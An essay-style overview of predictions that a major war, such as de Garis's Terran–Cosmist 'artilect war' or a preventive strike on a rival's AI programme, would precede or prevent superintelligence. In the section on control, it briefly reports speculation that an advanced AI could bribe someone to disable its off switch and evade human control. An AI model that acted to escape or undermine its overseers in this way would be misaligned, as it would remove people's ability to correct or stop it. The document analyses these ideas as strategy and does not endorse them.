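# Predictions that a major war would precede or prevent a technological singularity

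## What is being predicted, and how a war could come first

A technological singularity is the point at which technology produces minds that surpass humans in every intellectual respect, after which events are hard to foresee. Some futurists and strategists predict that a major war will come first, and some expect fear of such minds to cause it. The best-known is Hugo de Garis, who in 2008 directed a project to build an artificial brain at Xiamen University in China. In *The Artilect War*, he used "artilect" to mean a machine whose intellect is vastly above the human level. He predicted that supporters and opponents of artilects would fight a war late this century that would kill billions.

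Writers on international relations have since considered a different war, in which one great power attacks another to stop it from building superintelligent AI first. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) treat war as one of three dangers of a race between the United States and China, along with losing the race and losing control of the AI. They are much less certain of war than de Garis is. They find it hard to imagine either country attacking a nuclear-armed rival over research that looks harmless, but they do not rule it out.

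### The terms

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave the word "singularity" its present sense. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) described "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". John von Neumann had used the word earlier, but apparently for ordinary technical progress that keeps getting faster, whereas Vinge insisted that superhuman intelligence was the essence of the singularity. In a later talk, *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (2007), Vinge spoke of creating, or becoming, "creatures who surpass humans in every intellectual and creative dimension", and compared our grasp of what would follow to a flatworm's grasp of opera. His 1993 essay had allowed for both creating and becoming such creatures, since superhuman minds could arise from AI, large computer networks, close links between people and computers,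 or biological improvement of the brain. Most of the present argument about war concerns AI alone.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans. A system that could do both an accountant's job and a chip designer's would qualify, but a program that only plays chess would not, even if it beat every grandmaster. Superintelligence is AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, including developing cures, practicing law, engineering and planning military campaigns. Rendall and colleagues suggest that it could be as far above us as we are above frogs or fieldmice. A singularity brought about by AI would be the arrival of superintelligence.

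An intelligence explosion is a period of fast, self-reinforcing progress in which AI improves AI. The statistician I. J. Good, whom Vinge quotes, reasoned in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so each generation would build a cleverer one. Suppose a model takes a year to build a successor that is one fixed step better, and each later step takes half as long as the one before. Infinitely many steps would then take only two years, since 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) reserve the term for this case, in which capabilities go to infinity in finite time. Other writers use it for any burst of rapid progress, even one that limits on chips, electricity or data would eventually end. Each step could also take longer than the last, because good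 ideas become harder to find. Progress would then slow down even if machines did all the work, which is why Cunningham and colleagues do not accept that full automation guarantees an explosion.

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead so large that its holder can impose its will on all rivals and keep doing so. A state would have one if its AI could find every enemy missile submarine and mobile launcher and shoot down whatever the enemy still managed to fire. Analysts dispute whether superintelligence would give anyone such a lead. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could stop even a superintelligence from disarming an enemy this way, and others who expect spies to take the technology abroad before the leader can use it. But the belief that a rival will gain such a lead may be enough to raise the risk of war, because a government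 that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent, even wrongly, may be quick to fire in a crisis.

### Four claims that people run together

Someone who says that war will come before the singularity may mean only that a major war will happen first. They may also mean that fear of the singularity will cause the war, or that the war will delay the singularity or prevent it permanently, and each of these claims needs its own evidence.

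Suppose India and Pakistan fight a nuclear war over Kashmir in 2031 and twenty million people die. The dispute is unrelated to AI. American and Chinese laboratories continue their work, and superintelligence arrives in 2036, as it would have without the war. In this case a major war comes first, but fear of the singularity does not cause it, and the war does not delay or prevent the singularity. Small changes to the scenario would give other combinations of order, cause and effect.

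| Imagined war | Comes first | Fear of the singularity causes it | Delays the singularity | Prevents it for good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war over Kashmir; AI laboratories unharmed | Yes | No | No | No |
| War over Taiwan's status that wrecks its chip plants | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Attack on a rival's data centres that grows into a great-power war while the rival's work goes on at hidden sites | Yes | Yes | No | No |
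| War after which no society can ever again build advanced computers | Yes, loosely speaking | Possibly | Not applicable | Yes |

In the last row "first" is a courtesy, because a singularity that never happens has no date for the war to precede.

Whether a major war comes first depends on how long the singularity takes and on the annual hazard of war, meaning the chance that a war begins in a given year if none has begun before. A forecaster can therefore predict that war will come first without any theory about AI. If the hazard were a constant 1 per cent, a figure chosen only for the arithmetic, the chance of at least one war within five years would be 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 5 per cent. Over fifty years it would be about 39 per cent. Two forecasters who agree entirely about world politics can thus disagree about whether war comes first because one of them expects superintelligence sooner.

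Preventing a singularity forever is the most demanding of the four. Either the war must permanently destroy the means of building advanced AI, or the victors must enforce a ban that never lapses. Vinge thought in 1993 that even governments in deadly fear of the singularity could not stop progress towards it. He argued that every advance in automation brings such an economic and military advantage that a state which forbids it merely lets someone else have it. His argument concerns laws and customs, so it applies less clearly to a world in which war has ruined the chip industry everywhere. De Garis predicts that fear of artilects will cause a war before any exist. He names no winner in his 2008 paper, so he leaves open whether anyone builds artilects afterwards.

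### Routes to a war

De Garis predicts a war between people who want to build superintelligence, whom he calls Cosmists, and people who oppose it, whom he calls Terrans. A third group, the Cyborgs, want to become superintelligent themselves by adding components to their brains, and the Terrans consider them enemies too. Because opinion divides these groups, the fighting would take place within countries as well as between them.

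States could go to war over superintelligence even if they agreed that it should be built. A government that wants superintelligence only for itself might start a preventive war, attacking now because it expects to be weaker or defenceless later. Rendall and colleagues point out that states have gone to war before because they feared a rival's decisive advantage. They also see obstacles with AI, since policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and neither cyberattacks nor strikes on data centres would be certain to end a rival's programme. But they cite the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the United States risked nuclear war over a shift in the balance of power.

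A war over something other than AI may happen to come first. Taiwan is the usual example, because China and the United States could fight over its status whatever happened with AI. But Taiwan also makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to worsen the existing tension and make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to turn into war. Fear of falling behind in AI could then be one cause among several, and historians might never agree on how much it mattered. Older dangers also remain, and in 2007 Vinge thought a return to the Cold War's nuclear stand-off was very plausible if the singularity failed to arrive.

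The remaining route to war involves AI that falls well short of superintelligence. Military automation leaves commanders less time to think in a crisis, and a state that fears a sudden strike might even let a machine decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. Several governments have given assurances that they won't do this, but Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would hold back. The Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating launch decisions, and the researchers think a weaker state that is losing ground might find the idea attractive.

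Rendall and colleagues argue that AI which progresses unevenly can miss things that people grasp by intuition, even though automation might in principle make decisions more rational. They cite the strategist Kenneth Payne, who suggests that a machine built to assume rational opponents might have made mistakes in the Cuban missile crisis that American and Soviet officials avoided. An adversary could also feed such a system misleading inputs, or break into a command network without its owner's knowledge. Governments can't count AI capability the way they count aircraft or missiles, so two of them may each conclude that they would win. All this is reasoning from analogy, because no major war has yet begun in this way.

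A war of this last kind would have AI among its causes, but people who had never heard of the singularity could fight it. Such a war would therefore support the claim that war comes first, but not the claim that fear of the singularity causes the war. A war of humans against superintelligent machines is a different forecast, because it could begin only once such machines existed.

### How large a war

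De Garis means a war that kills billions of people, a toll he calls "gigadeath". He estimates that the Second World War killed between 50 and 100 million people, so even one billion deaths would be ten to twenty times as many. Strategists usually set no death toll. A war between the United States and China matters to them because of who is fighting and what weapons they hold. A usable definition of a major war that covers both views is a war fought directly between great powers, or one that kills at least ten million people.

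Every gigadeath war passes that threshold, but a war can pass it and kill far fewer than a billion people, so good reasons to expect fighting over Taiwan only weakly support de Garis's prediction. The size of a war also affects what happens to the technology. A naval war of a few months might leave most laboratories and power stations standing. A war that killed a billion people would take away many of the engineers, factories and paying customers that the chip industry depends on, and could much more plausibly delay the singularity for a long time. Arson at a data centre and a cyberattack that spoils a rival's training run are both conflict over AI, and either could be a step towards war, but neither is a major war in itself.

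### How near the singularity is in late 2026

Vinge wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if the singularity came before 2005 or after 2030. Experts still disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive, but in 2026 AI began to do a large share of the work of building AI. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced in September that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, "leads" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a human supervises; Claude does not work without people in any area that Anthropic measured. OpenAI's November update, *Research acceleration* (2026), reports that its agents' success rate on research tasks that take a person two to four hours rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October. According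 to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), OpenAI itself says that some of that rise may come from a change in which tasks researchers choose to hand over.

The closest outside look so far comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, which spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data. METR found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen since October 2025 at about 1.9 times the earlier rate (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports. METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the speed-up, according to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* Staff who used the company's best internal model told METR that it made them around twelve times as productive, which is hard to reconcile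 with a pace that has only doubled and suggests caution about self-reports. Readers cannot check most of this, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses.

AI progress can speed up without becoming an intelligence explosion. Cunningham, of METR, and colleagues ask whether progress would keep accelerating if the number of researchers and chips stayed fixed. In their basic model, it would if *a* + *b* × *c* is greater than 1. Here *a* is the percentage by which the flow of new algorithmic improvements grows when the efficiency of existing algorithms rises by 1 per cent, *b* is the same effect for a 1 per cent rise in AI capabilities, and *c* is the percentage by which capabilities rise with each 1 per cent of efficiency. They calculate from the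 available data that meeting this condition would require each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines benchmark results, to make AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. They roughly estimate the actual gain at 9 per cent, and it appears to be growing. They published in September, before METR's findings, but a doubled pace at Anthropic does not refute them, because the company was also adding computing power. Wen's survey of the technical literature, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), likewise finds that existing studies do not establish reliably accelerating self-improvement.

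Anthropic has set a warning threshold at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judges it plausible that the company's models had crossed that threshold by mid-July, though it agrees that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low. Such measurements could influence decisions about war, since Rendall and colleagues think a government would be especially likely to risk one if it could plainly see that a rival's leading AI systems were undergoing an intelligence explosion. At present, a foreign government reading METR's report would find most of the relevant evidence redacted.

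## The argument from values: de Garis's war between builders and opponents of superintelligence

Hugo de Garis, an Australian born in 1947, spent most of his research career trying to build artificial brains and came to believe that such work would end in war. He studied mathematics and physics, left Australia after avoiding conscription for the Vietnam War, and worked with computers in Belgium before returning to university at forty to study AI. In the 1990s he moved to Japan and announced that he would build a brain with a billion artificial neurons by 2001. He wrote in *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?* (2001) that his team, by then in Brussels, was only starting on one with nearly 100 million. The Brussels laboratory went bankrupt that year, and he taught in Utah and later in China until he retired in 2010.

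De Garis developed the idea of the war while he was building his machines. In a 1996 paper about the project, he predicted that people would face artilects late in the 21st century, and in August 1997 *Wired* ran an article about him headlined "The Architect of Man's Demise". He put essays on his website and invited readers to criticise them. For about ten years he presented both sides without choosing one, until friends called him a hypocrite and he declared himself a Cosmist. He answered his readers in a book-length draft in 2001, published the book in 2005 and condensed it into a short paper in 2008.

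De Garis was also a practised campaigner. In the 1980s he argued for men's liberation in the European media, which he says taught him how to promote an ideology. By 2001 he had helped to found a film company to put the artilect war on screen. He admits that he chose the names of the two camps to favour the Cosmists, that he made the division black and white for dramatic effect, and that most people probably have some sympathy with each side. His forecast could still be right, but he first divided humanity into two hostile camps as a way to start a debate, and his only data on the division were the roughly even votes he took at his own lectures.

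De Garis was himself torn between the two sides. In his 2001 essay he wrote that human extinction would be a smaller tragedy than artilects never existing, and he conceded that this sounded monstrous. The Nazis had murdered his second wife's mother at Auschwitz, and the thought of being remembered as the "father of gigadeath" horrified him.

### Why he expects artilects

De Garis first estimates that the brain processes 10¹⁶ bits per second, multiplying its 10¹¹ neurons by 10⁴ connections each and 10 bits per second for each connection. He then extends Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every year or two, to predict that a single atom would store one bit by about 2020. A hand-held object contains about 10²⁴ atoms. He calculates that if each could switch in a millionth of a billionth of a second, the object would process about 10⁴⁰ bits per second,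 or 10²⁴ times as many as a brain.

No manufacturer was selling memory with one bit per atom in 2020, and de Garis himself concedes that speed and size do not guarantee intelligence. His war does not depend on these numbers, because a machine only somewhat cleverer than its makers could frighten people enough to start a political movement. His timing depends more on how he thought engineers would build artilects. He expected microscopic robots to explore the brain, neuroscientists to work out its circuits piece by piece over many decades, and engineers to copy each piece into the next year's products. Language models instead learned from enormous amounts of text, and their makers did not first have to decipher the brain. He therefore has less reason to expect artilects to arrive late in the century, but no less reason to expect them at all.

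De Garis thinks that money and military rivalry would keep work on superintelligence going. He predicted that household robots, teaching machines and other artificial brains would become the basis of the world economy, so that millions of people would depend on them for a living. He also predicted in 2001 that the United States and China would compete to build the most intelligent weapons, because neither defence ministry could let the other get ahead, and the present rivalry between the two countries fits that forecast well.

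### What the camps want

Cosmists think human life is small compared with the universe. People live for about eighty years, while artilects might live forever, travel between the stars and understand things no human could. De Garis explains the appeal of building them with a story about a visitor who comes to Earth three billion years ago and alters every bacterium so that none can evolve into a multicellular creature. Plants, people and Beethoven's Ninth would then never have existed. He thinks stopping at human intelligence would be a similar loss, even if artilects turned out as badly for us as animals did for bacteria. His most extreme Cosmists value one artilect above a trillion trillion people, so they would accept any number of human deaths to build one.

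Terrans put the survival of humanity first. They fear that artilects would regard people as pests, or would kill them as casually as people swat mosquitoes. They would also dislike living beside minds so unlike their own, even if those minds meant no harm. Letting the Cosmists leave would not reassure them, because artilects built on a distant world could come back. De Garis imagines the Terrans threatening to destroy any space colony that declares its independence.

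The Terrans' best argument draws on de Garis's own doctoral research. He started with about a hundred random strings of digits, each describing a small network of simulated neurons that moved a pair of stick legs. He kept the strings whose legs walked furthest, copied them with random changes, and repeated the process hundreds of times. The legs eventually walked well, but he usually didn't try to find out how such networks worked. The Terrans argue that nobody could understand a brain assembled from huge numbers of these networks, so nobody could promise that it would stay friendly. Language models come from a different kind of search, but their developers can't reliably predict a model's behaviour from its internal numbers either.

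The Cyborgs would need very little hardware to turn themselves into artilects. De Garis calculates that a cubic millimetre of atomic-scale circuitry in the brain would have billions of trillions of times the processing capacity of the brain around it. A Terran would see such a person as an artilect in human disguise. De Garis expects the Terrans to grow more suspicious of everyone, because they couldn't tell by looking who was a Cyborg.

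If people could control artilects reliably, most Terrans would have no reason to fight. Readers proposed off switches and built-in rules like those in Isaac Asimov's robot stories. De Garis replies that nobody could guarantee that a rule would survive in circuits that keep evolving. Switching off a network that ran the economy would ruin millions of people, and a clever machine might bribe someone to disable the switch by offering a cure for cancer. These are reasons to think control might fail, but he has the Terrans reject any risk above zero, a standard no engineer could meet for any machine. People already accept some risk from nuclear weapons. If most people came to see artilects the same way, the Terrans might remain a small group with strong views.

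### How the quarrel becomes a war

De Garis describes much the same early steps in all his accounts. Robots improve every year, their owners notice that the gap with human intelligence is closing, and unease turns into a public debate. Political parties then form around the three positions. As panic spreads, assassins kill the heads of brain-building companies and saboteurs burn robot factories. The Terrans conclude that they must strike before artilects exist, because afterwards they would certainly lose. The Cosmists, who have been following the Terrans' arguments, arm themselves. When war breaks out, late twenty-first-century weapons kill billions. De Garis gets this figure by extending the upward trend in deaths from past wars.

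The accounts of 2001 and 2008 differ over who controls the governments.

| | De Garis in 2001 | De Garis in 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Who backs the builders | Industry and defence ministries, until governments turn against them | Industry and the American and Chinese defence ministries |
| How the Terrans gain power | Accidents turn the public, and then every government, against artilects | They seize a world government in a coup |
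| How the Cosmists prepare | They hide on an asteroid and develop a new weapon | They build up their own forces |
| What sets off the war | The Terrans discover the colony and threaten to destroy it | The Terrans begin killing Cosmists and Cyborgs, and the Cosmists hit back |
| Who wins | The Cosmists, perhaps after several wars | He does not say |

In the 2001 version, the politics change after an accident, which might be a household robot poisoning its owners or robot soldiers getting out of control. De Garis expects the United Nations to attempt a ban on machines above a safe level of intelligence, and countries that depend on selling robots, such as Japan, to resist it. Other countries would dismiss Cosmist researchers, spy on them at home and perhaps impose an embargo on any state that sheltered them. He thinks every government would probably adopt Terran policies in the end.

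A few hundred Cosmists would then leave Earth, disguised as asteroid miners or a religious order. They would work on artilects in secret and keep a weapon in reserve, such as a plague of microscopic machines that destroy brains. If the Terrans found them, each side could threaten to annihilate the other, which de Garis compares to the balance of terror in the Cold War. He then asks the reader to imagine that war breaks out. His reasons are the hatred on both sides and their powerful weapons, but the United States and the Soviet Union also had powerful weapons and a bitter ideological quarrel, and they never fought a major war against each other.

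If the Cosmists won, they might kill the last survivors on Earth, or ignore them and build artilects. A Terran victory would bring harsher repression, but de Garis expects a new secret society to try again a few decades later. The cycle might repeat until the Cosmists won. In this version, fear of the singularity causes a war before it happens, but the war only delays the artilects.

### Whether the Terrans would choose to fight

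In de Garis's scenario, the Terrans reason that killing a few million Cosmists is better than risking billions of lives. This reasoning depends heavily on an easy victory. Suppose that the world has 8 billion people, that artilects would kill all of them with probability *p*, and that a Terran leader counts only people now alive. Doing nothing would then lead to 8*p* billion deaths on average. A purge that was certain to succeed and killed five million people would lead to fewer deaths whenever *p* was above about 0.06 per cent.

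De Garis predicts a war that kills billions, and in a reply to a reader he gave the Terrans at least an even chance of beating the Cosmists. If *p* is the probability that artilects would kill all 8 billion people, the expected loss from doing nothing is 8*p* billion lives. If the war kills 2 billion people and the Terrans have exactly an even chance of preventing artilects, the expected loss is 2 billion plus half of *p* times the 6 billion survivors, or 2 + 3*p* billion. War therefore leads to fewer expected deaths than doing nothing only if *p* is above 40 per cent.

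A Terran leader who knows that the Cosmists are well armed therefore has much less reason to attack than one who expects a quick purge. De Garis treats the Cosmists' preparations as a step towards war, but preparations that the Terrans could see might deter an attack. The build-up he describes on the asteroid would not, because it is secret. Terrans who also cared about future generations would fight at a lower value of *p*, and those who refused to accept any risk would fight at almost any value. De Garis's war is therefore much more likely if such Terrans are in command.

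### Who would arm the Terrans

People can disagree bitterly about values for generations without raising armies. Americans have argued about abortion for decades, and a few opponents have murdered doctors, but the two sides have not fought a war. Slavery did lead to a civil war in the United States, where its supporters and opponents largely lived in different states with their own governments and militias. De Garis compares his debate to the one between capitalists and communists over who should own capital, which became dangerous to the whole world after governments with large armies took sides. Terrans and Cosmists would live in the same streets, and often in the same families. A few of them could carry out an assassination, but a war that kills billions would need soldiers, weapons and money on both sides.

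In the 2008 account, the builders have nearly all of these. De Garis expects the artificial-brain industry to be the largest in the world and Cosmism to be entrenched in both defence ministries. He went further in his earlier draft, imagining weapons laboratories that prefer Cosmist recruits and governments that hide the research as opposition grows. A Terran who sabotaged the work would stand trial for treason, and a Cosmist would replace him. The Terrans would then face the best-equipped forces in the world. A coup might still succeed if many officers secretly shared the public's fear, but then Cosmism would not be entrenched in the armed forces.

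The coup also depends on a world government, which de Garis thinks is likely to exist by mid-century. A single coup against it could give the Terrans power everywhere. Without a world government, they would have to seize Washington and Beijing separately, and if they succeeded in only one, the other country could keep building artilects without its main rival. Yet a world government would end the arms race that makes the builders so hard to stop, since each defence ministry backs them only from fear of the other. It could ban artilects by ordinary law and use its army to enforce the ban. So the military rivalry and the worldwide coup are hard to fit into the same period. De Garis could reply that the rivalry comes first and that its institutions outlast it, but he doesn't say so.

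The draft has a better answer to the question of arms: frightened voters pressure politicians, and governments already have armies. Democracies sometimes restrict a profitable technology after a disaster, so a series of serious accidents could plausibly produce Terran governments. But then the Cosmists would have no army. If every government opposed them, the police could round them up, and the conflict would become a war that kills billions only if a few hundred people on an asteroid could invent a weapon that threatens the whole Earth. De Garis calls this part of his story speculation.

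War would be more likely in the middle of the draft's story, when some governments have turned Terran and others have not. Each camp would then have territory, taxes and an army, so the story would not need a coup or an asteroid. De Garis mentions embargoes at this stage and says the conflict could take on overtones of international power politics, but he soon moves on to the point where every country agrees.

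### Whether opponents would have time to mobilise

De Garis says one reader's objection made him think more than any other. If machines went quickly from the first signs of intelligence to far beyond human ability, people wouldn't have time to form camps, let alone armies. De Garis accepted the point and called this interval the "climbing time". He thought there would probably be no artilect war if it lasted less than about five years. People might still fight the artilects themselves, but they would have no chance of winning. He thought ten years could be enough for the debate to grow into a war, and he expected the climb to last at least that long.

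The rate of progress matters a great deal. Suppose that machines begin with 1 per cent of the ability they would need to escape human control, and that their ability doubles every year. They would reach the threshold after 6.6 years, and a year before that they would be only halfway there. If their ability doubled every four months instead, they would need 2.2 years, and by de Garis's rule the war would not happen. These figures are only an illustration, because nobody knows how to measure the distance to such a threshold.

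De Garis expected machine intelligence to rise slowly because he thought engineers would have to copy the brain, and he expected the rise to start no earlier than 2030. If the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 counts as a first sign of intelligence, the rise began early and his five years will end in November 2027. AI progress has sped up since 2022, but no one has established that an intelligence explosion is under way, so the rise could still be slow enough for his war to break out.

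Secrecy would leave opponents less time to respond. De Garis estimates that national laboratories can be a decade or more ahead of what the public knows. If the rise in machine intelligence took twelve years, the public might notice only the last two. He also expects companies to make their products "warm and fuzzy" so that people do not worry about how clever the machines are becoming. He relies on researchers like himself to warn the public early, but he admits that people who see no intelligent machines will think the warnings are false alarms. If the weapons laboratories preferred to hire Cosmists, they would employ few people willing to give a warning.

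Opponents could also organise before the climb begins, in response to forecasts alone, and de Garis published his partly to make that happen. A movement that already had members, money and sympathetic politicians would need less than five years to act. It would probably still be much slower than a government with a standing army, which could attack a laboratory within weeks of deciding that it was dangerous.

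### Whether people would merge with the machines

Ray Kurzweil, the American inventor and futurist, expects people to merge gradually with their machines. If that happened, the two sides of a war would be hard to tell apart. Kurzweil and de Garis debated the future of artilects in a BBC programme, *Human V2.0*. By de Garis's account, Kurzweil was the optimist and de Garis the pessimist. Some of de Garis's readers made a similar case to Kurzweil's. One, who had heard de Garis lecture in Melbourne, suggested that artilects might be integrated into human life until "gradually they become us and we become them". Kevin Warwick, a British professor of cybernetics who appears with de Garis in the documentary *Building Gods*, has already taken an early step towards becoming a cyborg by experimenting with electronic implants in his own body.

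De Garis replies that merging would prevent the conflict only if everybody did it at the same rate. Rich countries would have the technology first, and millions of people would refuse it wherever they lived. He imagines a mother who has a grain of artificial brain added to her newborn baby. Almost all of the child's thinking would then be artilect thinking, so he says she would in effect have killed her baby. He expects most mothers to find the idea repellent and most Terrans to hate the results.

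De Garis is probably right that not everyone would merge with machines, but the rest would not necessarily go to war. The Amish refuse much modern technology and live peacefully among people who use it. They do not believe that their neighbours' cars will exterminate them, so the comparison shows only that refusing a technology is not enough to cause a war. Merging would also make it harder to recruit Terrans, because many potential recruits would have a child or a friend with an implant.

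The first implants would presumably be modest as well. De Garis usually argues from a device so powerful that the human part hardly matters, but he concedes that for a time the human and artificial parts of a Cyborg might contribute about equally. He also thinks Terrans might object less to a copy of a human brain running on a computer than to a pure artilect. He calls the possibility that everyone eventually becomes a Cyborg "harder to judge" than his other alternatives. In the 2008 paper, however, he says the spread of Cyborgs will only bring the Terrans' first strike closer.

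### Apocalypse and ways out

Robert Geraci, a professor of religious studies, describes *The Artilect War* as a religious apocalyptic scenario. Much in de Garis's writing supports that reading. He calls Cosmism a scientist's religion, speaks of building gods, and senses a "cosmic inevitability" in the rise of artilects. He also wonders whether many civilisations elsewhere in the universe have destroyed themselves at the same point in their history.

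A forecast can resemble religious prophecy and still be correct. People have described nuclear war in the language of the Last Judgement, for example, and nuclear weapons are real. Geraci's reading may still help explain the structure of de Garis's argument. Apocalyptic stories usually have two opposed sides and an unavoidable final battle. De Garis likewise describes two camps and a war he calls almost certain, although he admits that most people belong partly to both camps and is vague about who would fight.

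His certainty also varies from one text to another. In his essay, de Garis saw no way out of the war, "so relentless is the logic". In the draft of the same year, he considered eight ways in which humanity might avoid catastrophe and did not dismiss all of them. He found it "definitely" plausible that people would get used to artilects as the machines gradually improved, and that the artilects would then leave the planet, but he objected that responsible Terran leaders would never take the risk.

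De Garis came closest to accepting an escape in which the Cosmists flee into deep space and build artilects that leave the solar system. He wrote that this "might just be the one that happens in reality", but then decided it was unlikely, because billions of people on Earth would invent faster missiles than a small colony could and would eventually catch it. This reasoning favors a Terran victory, but elsewhere in the same draft he expects the Cosmists to win in the end.

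One correspondent warned de Garis that his horror stories might turn the public against AI and bring a ban on his own research. He answered that he would tone down his message if opinion became too hostile, but qualified this with "perhaps". He accepted that raising the alarm might hasten a war between Terrans and Cosmists. He thought the risk worth taking, because humanity would have a better chance of surviving that war than an attack by artilects.

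## The argument from strategy: attacking a rival before it builds superintelligence

De Garis never settles how the opponents of superintelligence would get an army. Governments already have armies, and a government might start a preventive war by attacking a rival's AI programme simply because it feared what the rival could do with superintelligence, even if it was trying to build superintelligence itself.

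### Why a promise may not prevent war

War destroys things that both sides want, so two governments that can roughly foresee how a war would end should prefer to agree on similar terms without fighting. The political scientists James Fearon (1995) and Robert Powell (2006) explained why they may fail to do so when one of them is growing stronger. The rising state can offer generous terms, but nobody can enforce them once it is strong enough to ignore them. Theorists call this a commitment problem, and it can lead the declining state to fight while it still has a chance.

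In a hypothetical example, two states are dividing goods worth 100, of which 10 are available this year and 90 in later years. If they fight now, the winner takes everything and each side suffers damage worth 10. The declining state has a 70 per cent chance of winning, so war is worth 60 to it (0.7 × 100 − 10) and 20 to the rising state. Both would do better with any settlement that gave the declining state between 60 and 80. But next year the rising state will have a weapon that makes it unbeatable, and it can then keep the remaining 90 whatever it has promised. The most it can hand over before then is this year's 10. The declining state therefore attacks, because it expects 60 from war and can be sure of no more than 10 from a settlement.

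Powell stressed that the shift in power has to be large and fast. A state that grew slowly could make a small concession each year, and waiting would never become ruinous for its rival. Katzke and Futerman (2024) recognise in *The Manhattan Trap* that the same condition applies to AI. If AI improved military power only gradually, other states could build their own systems and keep up. A sudden leap that disarmed every rival would be close to the worst case under the theory, because the losing side could never recover.

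Rendall and colleagues mention that AGI could also help states monitor arms control agreements and perhaps make binding commitments. But states would need these tools before the dangerous shift in power, and would have to trust machines that one of the parties had probably built.

### When an attack would seem worthwhile

A leader who is considering an attack has to compare the danger of waiting with the danger of nuclear war. In a very simple version of the decision, attacking pays when

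According to this argument, a state has reason to attack a rival before it builds superintelligence if the expected loss the strike would prevent is greater than the expected harm from nuclear escalation. The expected loss prevented is the chance that the strike works, multiplied by the probability the state assigns to the rival gaining a decisive advantage and by the loss if it does. The expected harm is the chance of nuclear escalation multiplied by the harm a nuclear war would do.

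As an illustration, let both losses be 100 and the chance of escalation 10 per cent. The right-hand side is then 10.

| Belief that the rival will gain a decisive advantage | Chance the strike works | Left-hand side | Attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 5 | No |
| 10% | 70% | 7 | No |
| 60% | 50% | 30 | Yes |
| 60% | 70% | 42 | Yes |

The decision to attack depends on how likely the leader thinks it is that the rival will gain a decisive advantage. A leader who puts the chance at 10 per cent would only break even if the strike were certain to work, while one who puts it at 60 per cent would attack even if the strike had a 50 per cent chance of working. If the strike has a 70 per cent chance of working, any estimate above about 14 per cent is enough, so a leader could attack while thinking that the rival would probably never gain a decisive advantage.

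If the two losses are equal and escalation is more likely than success, no degree of belief can justify an attack. The formula leaves out the leader's other options, such as spying or trying to catch up, and it treats a strike as either a complete success or a complete failure. It is useful mainly for finding out which disagreements matter.

An attack would not necessarily grow into a major war. The leader in the example attacks because nuclear war seems only 10 per cent likely to follow. If such judgements were accurate, nine out of ten of these attacks would not lead to nuclear war. Sustained fighting between American and Chinese forces would still be a major war, even without nuclear weapons.

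### How likely analysts think it is

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) of RAND, an American policy research institute, work through three scenarios in which fear of a rival's AGI could lead to war. They conclude that war is unlikely in absolute terms, but that a state is more likely to start one to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining a monopoly. Another version of the study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reports the same result.

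Import AI, a newsletter on AI research, quotes the study's four main variables. Three of them correspond roughly to the terms of the formula: the shift in power that leaders expect, how well an attack would work and what it would cost. The danger is highest when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, and think the change will be quick and the first country's lead will last.

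The remaining variable is whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable, which can reverse the decision. Take the cautious leader from the first row of the table, whose strike would gain only 5. Suppose this leader puts the chance of nuclear war with the rival at 10 per cent after an attack but 8 per cent even without one. The attack then adds only 2 percentage points of risk, a loss of 2 against the gain of 5, so it becomes worthwhile. Two countries that already expect to fight over Taiwan could therefore go to war over AI on quite weak evidence.

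The country in the lead is the likelier attacker because a government that already had AGI would know what the technology could do, while a government that was behind would have to act on a forecast. The leader could also use its AGI to plan and carry out the attack. A commentary by LawAI, an institute that studies law and AI, describes a scenario in which such a country sends the equivalent of 100 million Alan Turings against its enemies' computer defences and attacks before they have AGI of their own. But the commentary also notes that the United States and Russia could each respond with an enormous nuclear arsenal.

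A war to preserve a monopoly would begin after AGI but possibly before superintelligence, so it could still come before the singularity. If only a few months separated AGI from superintelligence, there might be no time for such a war. The war would mainly determine which country reached the singularity. It would be unlikely to prevent the singularity, because the attacker would keep its own laboratories running.

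### Deterrence by sabotage

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI co-founder Alexandr Wang think preventive action is much more likely. In 2025 they proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, a form of deterrence in which states sabotage any rival's bid for sole control of superintelligence. The sabotage could range from secret cyberattacks to missile strikes on data centres. They argue that because AI projects are relatively easy to sabotage, the great powers are already in this situation, much as nuclear powers live with the threat of mutual destruction.

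MAIM is meant to keep the peace. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, restates the argument as three claims: China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone has superintelligence; it will therefore act against the American programme; and the United States will then back down rather than risk a third world war.

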